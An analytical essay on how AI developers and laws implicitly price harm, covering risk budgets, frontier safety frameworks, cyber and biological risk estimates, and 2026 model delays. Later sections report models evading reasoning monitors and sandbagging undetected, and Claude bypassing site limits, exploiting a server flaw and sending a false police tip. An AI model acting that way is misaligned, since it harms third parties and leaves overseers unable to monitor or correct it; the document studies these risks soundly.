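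Suppose system A produces a net value of 80 cents per request and leaks sensitive personal data once in a million requests. System B produces 95 cents but leaks data five times in a million. If the developer puts a price on leaks, it should choose B whenever a leak costs less than $37,500, which is the extra 15 cents divided by the extra risk of 4 in a million. If it instead caps leaks at two per million requests, it must choose A, even if B would produce $100 per request.

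The budget protects people when a developer underestimates the price of a leak or overestimates its own revenue. It still implies a price, because a developer that chooses A gives up $37,500 for each leak avoided. As with the FAA's limit of three deaths, that price depends on which alternatives are available.

A budget alone also gives the developer no reason to reduce harm below the limit. Suppose system C leaks data 1.9 times in a million and produces 81 cents per request. Under RADE, the developer would choose C over A, accepting almost twice as many leaks for one extra cent, which implies a price of only about $11,000 per leak. A developer could avoid this by pricing leaks as well as capping them, which the framework permits for harms that have a defensible price. But Abbas and colleagues leave the most severe harms out of the sum, so reducing those harms further below the limit doesn't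 count in a system's favor, even when the reduction is cheap.

RADE's budgets also apply to each request rather than to the total. A limit of one severe failure per million requests allows one a day for a service that handles a million requests daily, and 1,000 a day for one that handles a billion. An AI developer could avoid this by capping the annual total, much as the FAA counts deaths across a whole fleet, and tightening the per-request limit as usage grows.

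The framework's treatment of priced harms depends on whose losses count. Yu and colleagues' estimate for copyright violations on a medium-sized chatbot service shows how much difference this makes. They assumed average damages of $31,591 but a lawsuit in only 0.2% of cases, so the company's expected cost is about $63 per violation. Abbas and colleagues insist that L should cover the damage to everyone affected, including people outside the company. They also put harms to people who never accepted the risk under budgets by default, and most victims of scams and cyberattacks would fall into this group.

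They don't say how large any budget should be, and they have not tested the framework on a real product. They accept that the budgets and prices are value judgements. They argue that operators should not set them alone and should at least publish them with reasons. An operator that chose its own budgets could make them large enough to permit whatever it already wanted to release.

A strict budget for harmful answers can stop a release that a price on harm would allow. If 1 in 100,000 requests is a jailbreak, Anthropic's 2025 filter would let through about 4.4 harmful answers per 10 million requests. A developer with a budget of 1 per 10 million would have to improve the filter or restrict the model, however much revenue it lost. Anthropic made a similar choice in November 2026, when it paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

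## Catastrophe thresholds in company frameworks and in law

Frontier developers have published frameworks for the most severe harms, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. Once a model reaches a stated level of danger, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold it back, however profitable a release would be. In this respect the frameworks resemble RADE's budgets, but few include a maximum probability. California and New York laws define catastrophe in casualties and dollars, which determines the risks a developer must manage but doesn't establish how much it should spend on them.

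### Capability, risk and harm

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as break into a company's network without human help. A risk threshold, such as the aviation regulator's limit of three expected deaths, combines the probability of harm with its size. A harm threshold is based only on the size of the outcome, such as 50 deaths in one attack.

Companies rely mostly on capability thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities before anyone is hurt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. But capability is only part of risk. A model that can break into networks poses much less danger when used only inside the company that built it than when sold to the public.

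Google DeepMind comes closest to a risk threshold. Its trigger for cyberattacks is a model giving help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's trigger describes only what the model can do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "severe scale", though its wording sounds more quantitative than OpenAI's.

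### What the three companies treat as a trigger

The table summarizes the main triggers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective 8 July 2026), and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. Anterola and colleagues still treated the Google DeepMind framework as current in July 2026.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
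|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for novices making known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without a human | Significant help for people with basic technical training; separately, replaces the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale |
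| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems without a human | None | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation | Progress accelerates substantially from historical rates |

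At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model. At the Critical level, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had found that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level. OpenAI had therefore still not settled its rules for Critical models when it needed them. The timing doesn't by itself suggest that OpenAI was evading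 its own rule, because it had written in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical.

Developers have sometimes applied safeguards against biological weapons risks before they were sure a model had reached the relevant capability threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold but treated it as High anyway, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A company that requires safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability is using a low cut-off. A misuse filter should do the same when missing a harm is far worse than blocking something by mistake.

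OpenAI tracks a harm under the framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not meet these criteria. The criteria focus the framework on sudden disasters, and OpenAI leaves harms that build up one user at a time, like those alleged in the GPT-4o lawsuits, to other parts of the company.

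### How Anthropic's thresholds have changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment only if the model was well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

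Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

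The same version removed cyberattacks as a category. The previous policy had described a worrying level of ability, including finding new chains of software flaws and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions, but said the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the category without resolving either question, though it still tests for these skills. The 2026 policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research.

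That omission had a visible effect two months later. The UK AI Security Institute had built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but no threshold in Anthropic's policy applied, so any restriction on the more capable model was at Anthropic's discretion.

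Anthropic has also rewritten its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In April 2026 the test was whether a model could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced expert teams. That month Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this test if it was read literally, but said a literal reading missed the danger it had in mind. In May it adopted the narrower test in the table, which a model meets if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic may have corrected a poor description of the danger or relaxed a limit that its models had reached. Outsiders can't tell which from the wording, and this is a general weakness of thresholds that companies write for themselves.

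The threshold for automated research has also changed. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling means making two years' worth of normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Since July 2026, the comparison has also included the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much to the work, so the threshold no longer applies if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere.

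The threshold covers progress that Anthropic only expects, so the company can act before the danger exists, which the FAA failed to do with the 737 MAX. But a finding based on expectations is hard for anyone else to check.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its plan for that level includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its own AI development and systematic tests of its models' behavior. If it publishes a risk report on such a model but removes important parts, at least one outside reviewer must see the removed material and comment publicly.

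### Measuring an acceleration

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' wording on automated research into one test. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the normal pace of progress for several months, while Anthropic's threshold requires twice the normal pace for a year. If "several" means three, both add one normal year's progress beyond the trend. Three months at five times the normal pace add 4 × 3/12 of a year's progress, and twelve months at double the pace add 1 × 12/12.

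The proposed shared threshold would apply when a company's models improve at least five times faster than trend over at least three months, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

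The two thresholds are equivalent only at exactly five times the normal pace. A company that progressed at four times the normal pace for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress, three times what Anthropic's threshold requires, without ever crossing the shared one. The paper describes its proposal as a floor that every company should be able to accept, but the floor is very low for a company whose progress is fast and steady.

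### Clauses about competitors

All three companies link their safeguards to what others do. Google DeepMind has written that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully raise overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

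Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. When a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals create most of the risk anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

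An example shows why such clauses are tempting and dangerous. Suppose two companies sell similar models, and criminals use them in attacks that cause 20 deaths a year. Each company could install safeguards for $50 million a year. If only one does, most criminals switch to the other model, and the safeguards prevent two deaths a year.

| Decision | Cost | Deaths prevented | Break-even value per death |
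|---|---|---|---|
| One company installs safeguards alone | $50 million | 2 | $25 million |
| The second company follows | $50 million | 18 | $2.8 million |
| Both together | $100 million | 20 | $5 million |

At the federal value of $14.2 million per death, neither company would install safeguards alone, although installing them together would be well worth the cost. Each could honestly calculate that its own safeguards would achieve little, and 20 people would die every year. An outsider inferring the companies' price for a life from these decisions would conclude that it was below $25 million, which is no criticism because the federal value is also below $25 million.

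Anthropic has made some commitments that address this problem. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a convincing case for safety, it will match or exceed their protections, and will delay development until it can. It will also delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building such a model. The most likely case falls between these two, with several companies close together and some of them having weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in that case, but it does not commit to one.

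### Exchange rates in the definitions of catastrophe

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to a catastrophe. According to Anterola and colleagues, the law defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They give the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

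Each definition treats a number of casualties and an amount of damage as equally serious, so dividing the damage by the casualties gives an exchange rate in dollars per casualty. For OpenAI, the table uses 2,000 for "thousands" and $200 billion for "hundreds of billions."

| Definition | Casualties | Damage | Damage per casualty | Value of the casualties if all died, at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
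| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | $710 million |
| OpenAI's severe harm | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million | $28.4 billion |

California's rate is about 40% above the transport department's VSL, which is surprisingly close for a rate based on two round numbers. But the figures are close only if all the victims die. The department values a serious injury at about $1.5 million, while the law counts it the same as a death. Fifty serious injuries would therefore come to about $75 million, less than a tenth of the damage that California treats as equivalent.

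OpenAI's rate is too vague to interpret. It would be $22 million per casualty with 9,000 casualties and $200 billion, but $450 million per casualty with 2,000 casualties and $900 billion.

Anthropic offers no rate. It uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophe differently. An attack that killed 500 people would meet the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s threshold but probably fall short of severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*.

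None of these rates is a price, because nobody has to pay it or compare it with anything. A price would help a developer decide whether a safeguard was worth buying. A safeguard that removed a 1% chance of an attack killing 60 people would avert 0.6 expected deaths, worth about $8.5 million at the federal VSL. The attack would be a catastrophe under SB 53's definition, but the definition doesn't help the developer decide whether to spend $5 million or $50 million on the safeguard. It contains no probability, and doubling both of its numbers would leave the exchange rate unchanged.

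The definitions also put no value on smaller harms. An attack that killed 49 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall just below both thresholds. Because the thresholds apply to a single incident, a thousand separate incidents with 40 deaths each would never reach them, while a price per death would count all 40,000 deaths. A legislature may still prefer a high threshold, since developers then don't have to prepare elaborate plans for every minor danger, and other laws cover smaller harms.

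### An expected-harm threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to connect these pieces by estimating how much harm a capable model would add each year, and how much a developer would have to restrict access to keep that harm below a limit. For each type of attack:

Expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the share that succeed and h is the harm from each success. The paper adds up the harm AI contributes across all types of attack, then multiplies the total by s, which represents how much dangerous use a form of access allows. It sets s at 1 for public access through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model, and at 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify.

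The calculation starts with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, and divides this among ten types of attack. One is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, with 500,000 attempts a year. The calculation assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, that 30% of those would succeed, and that each success would cost $550,000. The added harm is 50,000 × 0.3 × $550,000, or $8.25 billion a year. The same calculation across all ten types gives $67.9 billion a year.

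The table gives their results for each form of access. The two outer columns use the ends of the 90% confidence interval for the cost of cybercrime.

| Access | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
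| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut dangerous exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, of what public access allows. Across the confidence interval, the target would range from about 0.7% to 7%.

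These figures are illustrative. Apart from the total cost of cybercrime, the authors chose most of the inputs themselves, including how the $500 billion divides among types of attack and how well each form of access keeps criminals out. They had no measurements of how often vetting fails, and they describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors, not as evidence that any company's safeguards meet it. If vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as they assumed, the central estimate for vetted customers would also exceed $1 billion.

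Even the input with the best evidence, the success rate for attacks on large companies, is uncertain. The paper uses 60% because Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in six of ten attempts. The paper also multiplies separate estimates for each stage of such an attack and gets 8.4%, a sevenfold difference that it acknowledges but does not resolve.

The model leaves out AI's help to defenders, so its estimate may be too high. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, where the paper rates defensive AI as most mature. If better defences prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, still far above $1 billion.

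The estimate could also be too low, because the $67.9 billion includes only attacks that would not have happened without AI. Existing criminals could use the model too. If their success rates against the first six types of target rose to the levels assumed for new attempts, the added harm would be about $164 billion, and the target percentage would fall to about 0.6%.

The $1 billion limit is a bigger problem. SB 53 applies it to a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues apply it to a year's harm from millions of crimes, most of them small. They say they use it only as a reference point, but it is extremely strict, at 0.2% of their estimate of annual harm from cybercrime. By their estimates, even a model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion in harm a year if the public could use it. The limit would therefore have ruled out public access to much weaker models.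 It also leaves out the benefits to legitimate users, so it is a cap on harm rather than a cost-benefit test.

The paper bases its proposed trigger on a model's success rate, not on the dollar figures. It would require stronger safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack at least some of the time with a fixed amount of computing. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, it would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. The chosen interval does not prevent this, because a single success in ten attempts already gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A regulator that wanted to exclude lucky runs would need a higher bar, such as a lower end above 5%.

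### Why the biological case yielded no number

The same formula requires the number of attempted biological attacks, the share that succeed and the deaths from each success. Anterola and colleagues found that they could not estimate any of these from experience. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that the historical rate is effectively zero, nobody has observed an attack succeed at every step, and the number of deaths would be hypothetical. Experts can supply estimates, but there is no record of past attacks to correct them against.

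The paper divides an attack into stages, from planning to release, and multiplies the chances of success at each. If an attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of completing all the practical work that follows, the overall chance is 0.5%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise it only to 1%, because the practical work would still have a 1% chance of success. It is somewhat reassuring that current models help most with information and less reliably with hands-on skill.

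The reassurance may not last. At some stages an attacker has several possible routes, so the chance of passing those stages is higher than the chance of succeeding by any one route. Automated laboratories and AI design tools are also turning some practical problems into ones that information can solve.

Experiments have not settled how much models help overall. A RAND study found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without the language models of the time. In Anthropic's later trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of a preset signal of 2. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the true figures could easily have been above 2.

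Even a precise ratio would not give expected harm. Suppose a model doubles the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people. If the chance was 1 in a million, the model adds one expected death a year, valued at $14.2 million. If it was 1 in 1,000, the model adds 1,000 a year, valued at $14.2 billion. The developer cannot determine from any historical record which of these starting chances is closer to the truth.

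### The dispute over cost-benefit analysis

Two earlier papers support the attempt to calculate anyway. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend measuring misuse risks by expected harm. They would use that measure to set capability thresholds and leave the release decision to a fuller assessment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray and colleagues (2025), sets out six steps, from defining scenarios and estimating the risk without AI to combining the results. It relies on expert panels and on simulations that carry the experts' uncertainty through to the final estimate. Anterola and colleagues did not run those simulations, so their totals are point estimates.

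The main advantage of this approach is that it makes disagreements specific. A critic who thinks vetting works badly can change one number and see whether the conclusion still holds, as readers of Ford's memo could change its $200,000 figure. The approach also makes the developer consider who will have access, which a threshold based only on capability leaves out.

The opposing argument is that cost-benefit analysis works badly when experts can't agree on the probabilities or even list the possible outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this situation in its field, with a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, immature methods for anticipating misuse, and few organisations that list misuse scenarios systematically. A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated expected harm, just as users'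 mental breakdowns had no weight in OpenAI's release tests. A precise total may therefore make a developer more confident than the evidence justifies.

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish two traditions in risk management. The international standard ISO 31000 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so it includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51 focuses on preventing harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the second tradition for frontier AI. A goal in that tradition might be that no single failure should cause a death, however large the profit.

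Developers that refuse to calculate the trade-off still have to make it. Every model above a threshold carries some residual risk even with safeguards, and someone has to decide that it is small enough. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk and, in its compliance document, to keep residual risk within "acceptable levels" with safety margins. It doesn't quantify either phrase. Anthropic must explain whether benefits justify risks, but doesn't have to say how many expected deaths a given benefit would justify. The thresholds are public, but how much harm a developer will accept for a given benefit stays implicit in these later judgements.

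A break-even calculation partly avoids this problem because it requires less information than a full estimate. At the federal VSL, an attack that killed a million people would cost $14.2 trillion, excluding economic damage. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would therefore be worth buying if it lowered the annual chance of such an attack by at least 1 in 14,200. Experts might disagree a hundredfold about the true reduction, but that wouldn't matter if all their estimates were above this figure. If their estimates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the calculation could not settle the question, and the developer would have to rely on a fixed limit or its own judgement.

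## Models held back in 2026 and what a delay is worth

Anthropic and OpenAI both had to make such judgements in 2026, and several times they gave up revenue or research time to reduce a risk. An outsider can use these decisions to estimate the minimum price each company implicitly put on harm, if they can find out what the company gave up with each delay and how much harm it expected the delay to prevent.

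### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that the company gave access to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations so they could use the model to look for security flaws in their own products. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals with the same model could have found those flaws before anyone repaired them.

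Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. By then it had added safeguards, and software makers had had time to fix some of the flaws, but Anthropic had not waited for a less dangerous model. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was more capable than any model the company had made generally available. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5, the version without the safeguards, too risky to release publicly. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the public version could be about as dangerous if users could easily get around its safeguards.

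Under those safeguards, Anthropic had also downgraded certain requests without telling users, and it changed course after criticism. The US government was less satisfied with the remaining risk. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. The company restored them on 1 July.

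Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that such a model would add $39.3 billion a year in harm from cybercrime if the public could use it with safety filters, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers could. Over the nine weeks, the difference is about $6.7 billion, so by these estimates the restriction was worthwhile if Anthropic and its potential customers lost less than that. But by the same estimates, a public release with filters needs benefits of about $39 billion a year to justify it. Anthropic presumably thought its filters worked much better than these estimates assume.

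Vetting also failed at least once. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview was exposed through the flaw for about two weeks, without filters to block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

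### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber risk. In the 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

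OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after another of its models breached Hugging Face's systems in July. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". The company kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer. It restarted a large one on 28 August, after meeting new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

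OpenAI lost research time to those pauses, but they followed a breach that had embarrassed the company and harmed a third party. They may reflect its fear of a second incident more than what it would have given up to avoid the same risk before the breach. The decision to release Astra is more informative because OpenAI explained why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's results and a later test by the UK AI Security Institute.

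| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful cyber requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task, without production safeguards | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
| Compromises the institute's hardest simulated network, with cyber safeguards off | Never | Every completed run |

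The first three results support OpenAI's argument that Astra was safer to release than its predecessor despite being more capable. But a refusal rate of 91.5% offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone making 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added classifiers that look for misuse, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts, and monitors that can stop a task. It also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI warned that these protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of defenders.

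One safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring of the model's written reasoning for signs of wrongdoing, had become weaker. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI's main defence was that the model did these things under instruction and was otherwise less likely to break security rules. That is a reason to expect less misbehaviour, but weaker monitoring would make it harder for OpenAI to notice if that expectation was wrong.

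The AI Security Institute published its results in December, three months after the release. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. No security team was monitoring the simulation, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

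These results support OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical. They also show how much harm its safeguards have to prevent, since a computing cost of $50 per attack will not deter many criminals. But they don't establish whether the release was justified, because OpenAI's case depended on those safeguards and the institute had switched them off.

### A repair after unintended actions

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal work. The model had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026)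 adds that some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The company described the impact as minimal.

Fortune reported in October that, in one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A company can repair a fault quickly and still leave people exposed for a long time if it detects the fault late. Suppose a model takes one harmful action a week, and the developer needs nine weeks to notice the fault and one week to repair it, so ten harmful actions occur. Cutting the repair time to a day would prevent about one of them, while halving the detection time would prevent four or five.

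Over the summer, Anthropic had built a classifier to block models that probed their test environment aggressively or unexpectedly reached the internet. The classifier addressed a different failure, since a model with permission to browse can submit a false form without escaping its test environment. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations after the October findings.

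This is a broad restriction for harm that Anthropic considered minimal, and it resembles Waymo's decision to stop freeway driving after incidents without injuries. It might imply a high price for minor harm, but Anthropic may have feared something worse or wanted to avoid another complaint from a government agency. It could also replace some live tests with tests on simulated websites. The restriction also reduces safety if Anthropic misses behaviour that appears only on the real internet.

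### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic's pause came with the most public explanation. On 30 November, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, which is how reliably it follows its users' intentions and human values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision.

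Alongside its pause on general releases of new frontier models, Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later ones. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. That reassignment may set the company back more than the six-week pause, because it indefinitely takes people away from building models.

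Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. For a company worth more than $1 trillion, that is a gain of over $70 billion. Rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated all weekend, so the rise doesn't show that the delay cost nothing. But if customers and investors reward caution, a delay costs the company less than its lost sales would suggest, and the minimum price it implies for harm is lower.

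Some staff thought much longer delays were necessary. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published six days earlier, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, some thought the companies should stop training new ones, and others feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources were anonymous and described beliefs rather than estimates of risk, but these employees had seen models that outsiders had not.

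A company that holds a model back from customers gives up revenue and prevents misuse by the public, but the model can still be stolen or cause harm when the company itself uses it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The models involved in the Hugging Face breach had not been released.

### The break-even sum for a delay

The break-even test for a safeguard against a million-death attack works for a delay too. A delay that costs C is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill N people by at least:

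C ÷ (N × VSL)

For a hypothetical $10 billion delay and a million deaths, that is about 0.07 percentage points, or 1 chance in 1,420.

If the disaster would strike Americans at random, a reduction of that size would lower each person's risk of death by about 2 in a million. At the federal VSL, each person would pay about $29 for that reduction, for a total of $10 billion across 340 million people. The change in each person's risk is therefore small enough for the VSL to apply.

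The more dangerous the model, the smaller the share of its risk that a cut of 0.07 percentage points represents. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the delay has to remove only 7% of it, but if the chance is 0.1%, the delay has to remove 70%. If the chance is below 0.07%, even a delay that eliminated the risk would not be worth $10 billion.

A delay can reduce risk by giving the developer time to build better protections, or by postponing the arrival of dangerous systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the second effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because research continues while one training run waits.

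Postponing the danger by two and a half days would rarely justify $10 billion on its own. If dangerous systems brought a constant annual chance of a disaster that killed a million people, that chance would have to be about 10% for two and a half fewer days of exposure to lower the risk by 0.07 percentage points. If the delay had postponed the danger by the full six weeks, an annual chance of 0.6% would have been enough. The case for Anthropic's delay therefore depends almost entirely on what its staff do with the time.

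Waiting before using each new model for research slows progress more, because the delay recurs with every model. The table gives the group's median estimates, assuming developers follow the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
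|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait, but considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes careful choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that much would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, and he recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. They disagree mainly about how much a month of extra work can improve safety, which is also the number missing from the break-even calculation.

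### When a developer chooses to test first

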